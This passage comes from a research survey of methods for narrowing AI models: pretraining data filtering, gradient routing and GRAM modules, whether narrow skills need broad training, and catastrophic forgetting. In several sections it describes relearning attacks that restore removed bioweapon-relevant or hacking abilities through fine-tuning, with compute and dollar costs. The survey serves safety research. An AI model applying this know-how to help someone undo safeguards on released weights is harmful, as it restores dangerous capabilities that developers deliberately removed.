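Some researchers think that narrowing a trained model starts too late. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. A developer can act during pretraining instead, by filtering the unwanted material out of the training text, or by confining what the model learns from it to certain weights and then deleting those weights.

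### Filtering the training text

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They made a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by having a language model pick them out of about 15,000 papers on such topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further review. A small classifier could then check the rest and reject only those that were really about the dangerous topics. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

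The researchers pretrained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. Their strong filter dropped every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter also used the classifier, but only in the annealing stage, to let some harmless biology text back in.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the model scored 43% without filtering, 35% with the strong filter and 34% with the weaker one. Corrected for guessing, filtering lowered the score from about 24% to between 12% and 14%. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the strong filter cut the score from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The strong filter also cut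 the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weaker filter left it almost unchanged.

Anthropic tried a similar approach with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that their filter lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its lead over random guessing. They found no significant loss on harmless tasks. The drop is small in percentage points partly because the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge.

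Their study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on the test documents, which language models had written. But when the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the test documents.

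### Undoing the filter

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text withheld from their training, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defenses the researchers tried. One of those defenses was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Customers who adapt a published model to their own work could therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident if the model relied on circuit breaking instead of filtering.

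Gathering the data for such an attack could be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering is much less effective when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and gave the models the abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no defense held up when attackers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can also be useful, since a company that runs its own model could let only approved users search the papers it filtered out.

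Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Models that Maini and colleagues trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

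### The protein-model study

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. These models are useful in biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish their weights.

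The researchers trained models of a widely used design, ESM-2, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was to predict how mutations change what a protein does. For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions 36% as much with filtered data as with unfiltered data. For other proteins the figure was 99%, so the filter was highly selective. Filtering also had more effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford (2026) had found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

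However, filtering mostly damaged predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had learned this family best. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then raised the filtered models to the level of the unfiltered ones. For the largest model this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 billion billion arithmetic operations), or less than $80 of rented computing. Even data that the filter allowed gave an attacker some help. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one. The measurements taught the model the task, which it could then partly apply to viruses.

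Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Scale, an AI company that worked with Princeton University, the University of Maryland and two other organizations, reports that harmful knowledge may remain in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

The protein study seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues in large part because the two groups judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with post-training defenses that fail within a few hundred steps, while Maiwald and colleagues ask what an attacker would have to pay to undo it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the longest attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter text models took about 13 exaFLOPs. Restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already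 had suitable text could undo the text filter for less than $100.

The availability of data is a more important difference. Protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can download what the developer left out, whereas an attacker who wants papers on biological weapons has to find and select them. The tests may also matter, because the protein models were tested on predicting the same kind of sequence that the attackers fine-tuned them on, while the text models were trained on papers and then tested on answering questions.

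Filtering is therefore the most durable method either group considers, but it doesn't stop a competent attacker who has the weights and the data. In the protein study, the cost of restoring the ability rose steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

### Confining an ability to removable weights

During training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error. It uses the result, called the gradient, to adjust the weights and reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks the gradient for chosen weights on chosen text, so the model can only store what it learns from that text in other weights.

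In one method, researchers add extra neurons to some of the model's layers to make an ability removable. They then pretrain the model on all the text, but stop the original neurons in those layers from learning from selected words in the unwanted text, so the added neurons learn that material instead. After training, they delete the added neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on wanted text to repair the damage.

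Routing requires labels for the unwanted text, and a developer who has labels could filter that text out instead. But routing still works when many labels are missing. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position, although nobody had routed them. The researchers call this absorption. Once some neurons are useful for a subject, they also become active on unlabelled text about it and reduce the model's error there, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn.

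"Gradient Routing" tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mention forests or trees as the unwanted text. When every such story was labeled, filtering withstood retraining better than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering, though it also damaged performance on the wanted stories more. The paper also routed 20 words related to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons at first hurt predictions on general text slightly more than on virology. After the repair and retraining on two virology documents, prediction error was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.03 higher on general text. Retraining on two documents is a very light attack, so this is only weak evidence of removal.

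In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights, although the whole network makes the prediction. They switch the reserved weights off for text labelled as wanted, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. When training ends, they set the reserved weights to zero.

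They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and one trained without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, and the filters either let it through or removed the whole article. Masking slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%.

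A separate experiment, with Spanish as the unwanted ability, measured how much of what a model learns from unlabelled text ends up in the weights that remain after deletion. A 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on just under a million tokens of it.

Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the Wikipedia models until they matched an ordinary model at biology. This took 350 steps for both the masked model and the stricter filter, 325 for the weaker filter, and 50 for RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. Masking therefore did about as well as filtering against this attack, but the model was far smaller than any that could help a weapons maker.

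### Several removable modules in one model

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each sensitive subject its own removable part. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method. In every layer, a small module for each subject sits beside the much larger shared network. When the model trains on virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module then always learns from the result, but the shared weights learn from only some of the batches, half of them in the main experiment. (Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the shared weights as frozen.)

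Training on general text always updates the shared weights. In a fifth of the general batches in the main experiment, it also activates and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the model works with modules on or off. After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules, or delete them before publishing the weights. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

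Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same prediction error. On children's stories, a 26-million-parameter GRAM model had an average ratio of 0.95 for topics whose module was on, and separately filtered models had 0.96. For one example topic with its module off, the ratio was 0.61 for GRAM and 0.65 for filtering. Both were well above zero because a model that has never seen stories on a topic can still use what it knows about stories in general.

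The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM closely matched filtering on the abilities it kept and those it removed. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had left the unlabelled virology in the training text. In further tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and both removed more of the unwanted ability as the models grew.

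GRAM also withstood a fine-tuning attack about as well as filtering did, whereas the same attack mostly reversed an unlearning method. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover some of the ability, as such attacks do with filtered models.

A simpler method, which pretrains a model without any of the sensitive text and then trains a small add-on for each subject, did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on several subjects at once or left data unlabelled. They measured only prediction error, and they don't know whether later stages such as instruction training would preserve the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

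### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

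The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. This is unsurprising if exploiting a flaw depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The cuts may also have come too late to count as filtering from the start. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, and neither news report establishes whether Moonshot had filtered K3's original pretraining text. If it had not, K3.1 Pro started with any hacking knowledge K3 had.

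Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts took Kimi from above that model to below it. These scores describe the model as Moonshot trained it, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it further, and material about hacking is probably easier to find than material about biological weapons.

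### What acting early costs

Someone has to decide what to leave out of hundreds of millions of documents. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, which could keep the harmless parts of a document. Labeling the data more accurately doesn't help when the wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues warn that a filter broad enough to stop a model from working out weapons biology from general biology could make the model useless to biologists.

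Filtering also requires a new pretraining run for every version of the model. GRAM avoids this for the subjects the developer chose at the start, but adding another subject later requires either pretraining again or using a post-training method. Someone who already has a trained model, as Meta did with Code World Model, cannot go back and filter its data. Distilling that model into a new one on filtered text approximates filtering and takes less compute than pretraining again.

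Developers make these choices before they know everything the model will be used for. If a vaccine laboratory later wants the virology that a developer left out, the developer can train a copy of the model on the missing text. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may work less well than including the text in pretraining. If developers discover a new danger after pretraining, the knowledge behind it is already spread through the weights.

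Masking and GRAM need a blacklist, just as filtering does. Pretraining only on approved text would protect against more of the dangers nobody listed. But it would require a separate pretraining run for each product, and a coding model trained only on code might be worse at coding.

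## Does narrow skill depend on broad training?

A model trained only on code might code poorly if hard skills depend on easier ones that its training left out. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to study this kind of dependence in small neural networks.

### A hard task made of easier ones

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Each input in the task has a few control bits, followed by a longer string of task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of positions in that string. When one control bit is on, the network must output the parity of the task bits at that control bit's positions. When several are on, it must output the parity of the task bits at all their positions combined. The network has to learn the positions from examples.

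Suppose there are two control bits. The first covers the first and fourth task bits, and the second covers the second and fifth.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101110 | First and fourth | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 101110 | Second and fifth | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101110 | All four of these | 3 | 1 |

Problems with one control bit on are atomic, and the others are composite. The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each of which selected four task bits, so the composite task with every control bit on required the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four atomic tasks and this composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, usually in the first 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2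 billion examples.

Parity is hard for neural networks because they learn through small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions does no better than one that has found none, since the missing bit flips the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that a method that learns only from average correlations needs exponentially many measurements or exponentially fine precision. The examples contain the answer, and a program can solve for the positions by treating each example as a linear equation, but ordinary neural network training doesn't work that way.

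The atomic tasks divide the problem into manageable parts. A network can compute the four atomic parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in its second, so it never has to find all 16 positions at once. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly, and fewer of them succeeded (19 of 40), which fits this explanation. But these networks still learned faster than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the atomic tasks must also help in some other way.

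Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites two more successful specialists: AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather.

Language may be more like the parity task. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied chains of reasoning that combine facts in the prompt with facts the model must already know. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model must know that quarterback is a position in football. They proved that a model trained only on chains of *k* steps needs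 an amount of data or computing that grows exponentially with *k*. If the training data also includes shorter chains, a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) can learn the task with amounts of data and computing that grow only polynomially.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a related effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They invented biographies and asked questions that combined a memorized fact with one in the prompt. A model trained directly on such questions answered 90% correctly when the chain of relations was familiar, but 18% when it included a relation the model had never practiced. Models that first learned to use each kind of fact separately, and then had reinforcement learning on the combined questions, did much better on unfamiliar relations.

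In all three studies, the extra training that helped was on parts of the task itself. A coding model may need arithmetic, logic and English because they are parts of coding, but these results don't suggest that it needs virology.

### Acquiring a skill and keeping it

Needing broad training to acquire a skill is different from needing broad ability to keep it. A surgeon may have needed organic chemistry to get into medical school but can forget most of it and still operate. If models are similar, a developer can train a broad model first and narrow it afterward. Narrowing after training is ruled out only if the model still uses its other abilities to do its job.

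The parity result is about acquiring a skill. It counts against training a narrow model from scratch, so Michaud and colleagues went on to study pruning broad networks into narrow ones. A narrowed network must still keep some of what it learned along the way. If it computes the composite answer from the four atomic parities, it must still compute them internally, though it doesn't need to be able to answer the atomic questions.

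Michaud and colleagues end by describing two ways general models might work. A model may have learned many separate circuits, each for a particular kind of task. In that case, developers should be able to make a competent specialist by transferring only the circuits its job requires. Or the model's intelligence may come from a single unified algorithm, in which case making a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard.

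A mixture of the two is also possible. A model could use the same reasoning for everything but store its facts separately. A developer could then remove virology facts without making the model worse at programming.

### Specialized and general models

The evidence from VibeThinker-3B, a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, is also mixed. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3 on AIME26, a mathematics competition, about the same as models more than 200 times its size. It was also strong at competitive programming but trailed larger models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science knowledge. The paper suggests that the ability to reason about problems with checkable answers can fit into a small network, while broad knowledge needs many parameters.

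But VibeThinker-3B also learned from broad data. Xu and colleagues started with an existing coding model, trained it on mathematics, programming, science, general conversation and following instructions, and only then concentrated on harder reasoning problems. Stronger models wrote many of the worked solutions used in training. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can reason well without wide knowledge than that it can learn to reason well from narrow training. An earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters was weaker at programming, which *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributes mainly to a base model trained mostly on mathematics.

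Controlled pretraining shows more clearly what each subject contributes. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, leaving out either mathematics or standalone code and replacing it with more of the other material. Including mathematics raised scores on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37%, but lowered scores on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does, by 17%. Including standalone code lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. A developer training a coding model would therefore want some mathematics but not necessarily everything else. The developers of Mify-Coder, a small coding model, chose a mix of 78% code, 12% ordinary text and 10% mathematics (*State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model*, 2025).

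Zhao and colleagues' main models also bear on the choice between circuits and a single algorithm, because they send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites this kind of design as evidence that seemingly general models do best by specializing internally. However, Zhao and colleagues' models also have a shared expert that processes every token, and leaving out code changed which experts handled mathematics as well as which handled code.

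General models have beaten specialists in biology, but the comparisons are hard to interpret. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their trillion-parameter scientific model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. Their model scored 78.14 on a protein-fluorescence task and the specialist scored 2.57, but their model was also larger and its version of the data was more fluently written. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 25.0% for four science specialists and 37.3% for 24 general models, without controlling for size or training. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* argues that a focused model should instead beat a general one of equal size in the focused model's own field, but its formal argument assumes the disputed point, that fields are independent of one another.

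Fewer studies address whether a model needs its other abilities to keep a skill. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) describes 16 language models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for a different domain. Performance fell by about 1% when only the two most relevant models were used for each set of test questions. The other 14 therefore added little, though each of the two was still a complete language model.

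Goedel Prover, which writes mathematical proofs in the computer language Lean, had become almost unable to use general software tools, such as weather services and databases. It could evidently write proofs without displaying that ability. But *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on Lean tools alone restored most of the ability, so it had only been suppressed. Goedel Prover is therefore weak evidence that a model can do without an ability that has been removed.

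Many jobs also require general abilities directly. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that specialized systems often have to combine knowledge of their field with general reasoning, instruction following and open-ended communication. For example, a coding assistant has to understand what a customer wants. Its whitelist should include the general abilities its job requires, but it can still leave out abilities the job doesn't need.

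### Transfer between subjects

If models use one general algorithm, reinforcement learning on one subject should improve others. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised its score on a mathematics test by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics. However, the model scored 98% on a logic test after training on logic, but only 26% to 33% after training on any other subject.

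*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects. To improve at logic, simulating programs and reading tables, they mostly needed training data from the same subject. Training on other subjects also helped less on the harder mathematics and programming tests. Both research teams suspect that transfer works best for subjects the model saw often in pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning may be bringing out an ability the model already had, which is weaker evidence for a single algorithm than teaching the model a new ability would be.

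Transfer creates a problem for passive narrowing even if a model doesn't need its surplus abilities. Training on wanted tasks may maintain or revive abilities that the developer left off the whitelist, as training on Lean tools did for Goedel Prover. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8%, so it may be hard to predict which subjects will be affected.

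### Dangerous knowledge from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues worry that removing every description of a dangerous procedure may not be enough if a model can work out the procedure from, say, two textbook facts and some reasoning. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the facts or weaken the reasoning, and a model that teaches biology may need all three.

A model that has learned separate skills can't necessarily combine them. When Cheng, Yin and colleagues trained their model only on the two separate skills, it answered 35% of the combined questions with familiar chains, compared with 90% for the model trained on such questions. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine the skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes similar work in which models learned individual functions, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of another.

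A narrowed model might therefore fail a test of dangerous knowledge but regain the ability with little training, because it still has the parts of that ability. Comparing it with a model trained from scratch on filtered data might not reveal this. If the filter removed only descriptions of the dangerous procedure, the filtered model would have the same parts and might learn the procedure just as quickly. The narrowed model would then meet the usual standard for removal but still be dangerous. A stronger model might also combine the parts without further training.

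How much useful knowledge must be removed along with the harmful depends on the deployment. A coding assistant can lose the harmless parts of virology too, because it doesn't need them. A biology tutor needs many of them, though not necessarily facts that can only be learned by experiment, such as which mutations made a particular virus more contagious. Hacking is a harder case for a coding assistant, as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested, because it uses many ordinary programming skills.

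### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether a model needs broad ability to keep a skill by making two copies of a strong general model. They would narrow one copy to programming and give the other the same amount of training on the same programming data, without removing any abilities. Both copies would then attempt difficult programming problems, including unfamiliar kinds, because Cheng, Yin and colleagues' model did well until it was tested on a new relation.

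The researchers would also have to confirm with relearning attacks that the surplus abilities were gone, because otherwise the narrowed copy might still be using them. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python text, so their results don't settle this.

Repeating the experiment with more abilities removed each time would help distinguish the two pictures of how models work. Researchers might remove virology first, then history and law, and finally mathematics. If models consist of separate circuits, programming performance should not fall until they remove something that programming uses directly. If models depend on a single algorithm, it should be hard to remove even distant subjects thoroughly without making the model worse at programming.

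To test whether a model needs broad training to acquire the skill, researchers would have to pretrain two more models of equal size with equal computing, one on code alone and the other on a broad mixture. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test but removed only one subject at a time. If the code-only model programmed worse than the broadly trained one, and the narrowed copy of the general model programmed as well as the unnarrowed copy, developers would do better to train broadly and narrow afterward.

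## Do models forget what fine-tuning leaves out?

The cheapest way to narrow a broadly trained model would be to fine-tune it on its intended use and let its other abilities fade. A company that sells a coding assistant already fine-tunes its model on code, so this would cost almost nothing extra, and nobody would have to list the dangerous abilities to remove. It would work only if networks lose abilities that they are no longer trained on. Small networks often do, and researchers have spent decades trying to prevent this forgetting.

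### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that has learned task A and then trains only on task B may abruptly lose the ability to do task A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when the networks under study had a single hidden layer.

Forgetting happens because the gradient at each training step reflects only the error on the current examples. If a model has learned task A and is then trained only on task B, training changes the weights that both tasks use to reduce the error on B, even if that ruins performance on A. Mixing in examples of A prevents this because the gradient then reflects the errors on both tasks.

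But a weight that has no effect on B's error has a gradient of zero, so training on B doesn't change it. Ordinary training therefore damages unused abilities only where they share weights with the new task. Weight decay does shrink unused weights, but very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, both common for fine-tuning, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 1%.

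Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which protects an old task by making its most important weights hard to move. While the network learns task B, training minimizes

*L*(B) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − *a*ᵢ)².

*L*(B) is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and *a*ᵢ is its value when training on task A ended. *F*ᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply A's error rises when that weight moves. The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to *a*ᵢ, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. With λ at 1, moving a weight 0.2 away from *a*ᵢ adds 0.2 to the total if its *F* is 10, but 0.002 if its *F* is 0.1.

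Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games, which one network learned in turn. They capped each game's score at 1, roughly human level. With ordinary training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1 because the network forgot how to play each game as it learned the next. With the penalty, it learned to play several.

Reversing such techniques, as Casper suggests, would mean putting a minus sign before the penalty. Training would then lower the total by moving the weights that mattered most to the old task. But the squared distance has no upper limit, so training could keep lowering the total forever by pushing a few weights further away. The developer would have to cap the distance.

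The importance values are a harder problem, because calculating them requires examples of the old task. If those examples are virology papers, the method needs a blacklist and is no longer passive. A developer could use a broad sample of text instead, but many weights that matter for general text also matter for code. The amount of overlap would depend on the tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that networks used more separate weights for tasks that differed more, but still shared the layers nearest the output.

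### Larger models forget less

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) studied image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures. Each classifier learned to recognize five kinds of object, including airplanes and cats, and then five others. After learning the second five, a network with 5.7 million parameters had lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million had lost less than 0.5%.

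Larger size didn't clearly reduce forgetting in networks that had no pretraining. In the larger pretrained networks, the internal patterns for different kinds of object overlapped less, which may be why they forgot less when they learned new kinds. Ramasesh and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on language models, but saw a similar trend. This trend is discouraging for passive narrowing, because modern language models are far larger than even the largest network they tested.

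Abilities that do seem to disappear may still be there. In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that a different prompt can bring back abilities that a language model appears to have lost in fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning skews which task the model infers from the prompt but leaves the abilities in place.

### The thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for the surviving abilities inside small networks. They pretrained a network to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In one version, every fine-tuning string had one more b than a, so the network could answer correctly by counting a and adding one. A network that had seldom counted b during pretraining soon stopped giving correct counts of a.

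Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's counts of a and damaged its counts of b. The network had kept its old ability and learned a small adjustment on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. This result came from fine-tuning at the low learning rates developers usually use. Higher rates sometimes changed the network more deeply.

Retraining the network to count a also worked quickly in most versions, taking between 100 and 1,000 steps. The slowest version took about 3,000, two-thirds of the 4,500 needed by a network that had never learned to count a, so fine-tuning seems to have done some real damage in that case.

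A second experiment came closer to passive narrowing. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them on stories without twists. Leaving the twists out did little. Depending on the learning rate, 44% or 69% of the stories the models then wrote still had a twist. A stronger procedure cut this to 12%, the same as a model never trained on twists, so by that test the ability was gone. But after 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the models from the stronger procedure used them in 44% to 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the model that had not trained on them before.

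### Hidden facts and lost facts

These experiments used tiny models and simple skills. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They used invented biographies to control exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

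Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the facts by briefly retraining it on questions about half of the original people, then asking it about the other half. The retraining couldn't have taught it those answers. The model scored nearly 100% when tested this way after the first 150 steps of training on the new task, and 96% at the end of that training, about 62,000 steps later. It had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer that kind of question, which they call spurious forgetting. Goedel Prover fits the same pattern, since it regained its use of general software tools after a little training.

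Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation of how a fact can vanish from the output and survive in the weights. In their simplified model, the internal pattern that stands for the subject of fact *i* is

*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ,

where μ is a part common to all facts, *e*ᵢ is a part unique to this one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the common part. Any two patterns overlap by about α. Learning a batch of new facts therefore pushes the internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. If the new answers are of a kind the old facts never use, the push makes the new answers win. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so undoing the push brings them back. The unique parts also overlap slightly, and this does slow, lasting damage to individual facts.

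Palit and colleagues saw both effects in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, its recall of older facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered. They found the largest single direction in the total change to each weight matrix and subtracted it. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. The method isn't much use to an attacker, because anyone able to calculate the change already has the original weights.

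Some forgetting therefore does happen, and it grows with further training. It should also be worse in a model with no spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) found that small models pretrained close to their capacity could not absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. In models with spare capacity, low learning rates reduced forgetting, and so did having the model rehearse text it had written itself. A developer who wanted forgetting could reverse these choices, but would have little control over what the model lost, which might include some of its programming ability.

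### How much released models have forgotten

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured forgetting in models that companies and research groups had released. They used 12 public tests to compare almost 30 models with their earlier versions. A model can lose one fact and gain another without changing its average score, so they counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the additional training and wrongly afterward.

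Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later fail. On a test with *k* options, if a model scores *a* before training and *b* after, guessing should account for a share of questions equal to

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*).

A model that falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test would therefore go from right to wrong on about 2% of the questions by chance alone. After subtracting such chance losses, Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models.

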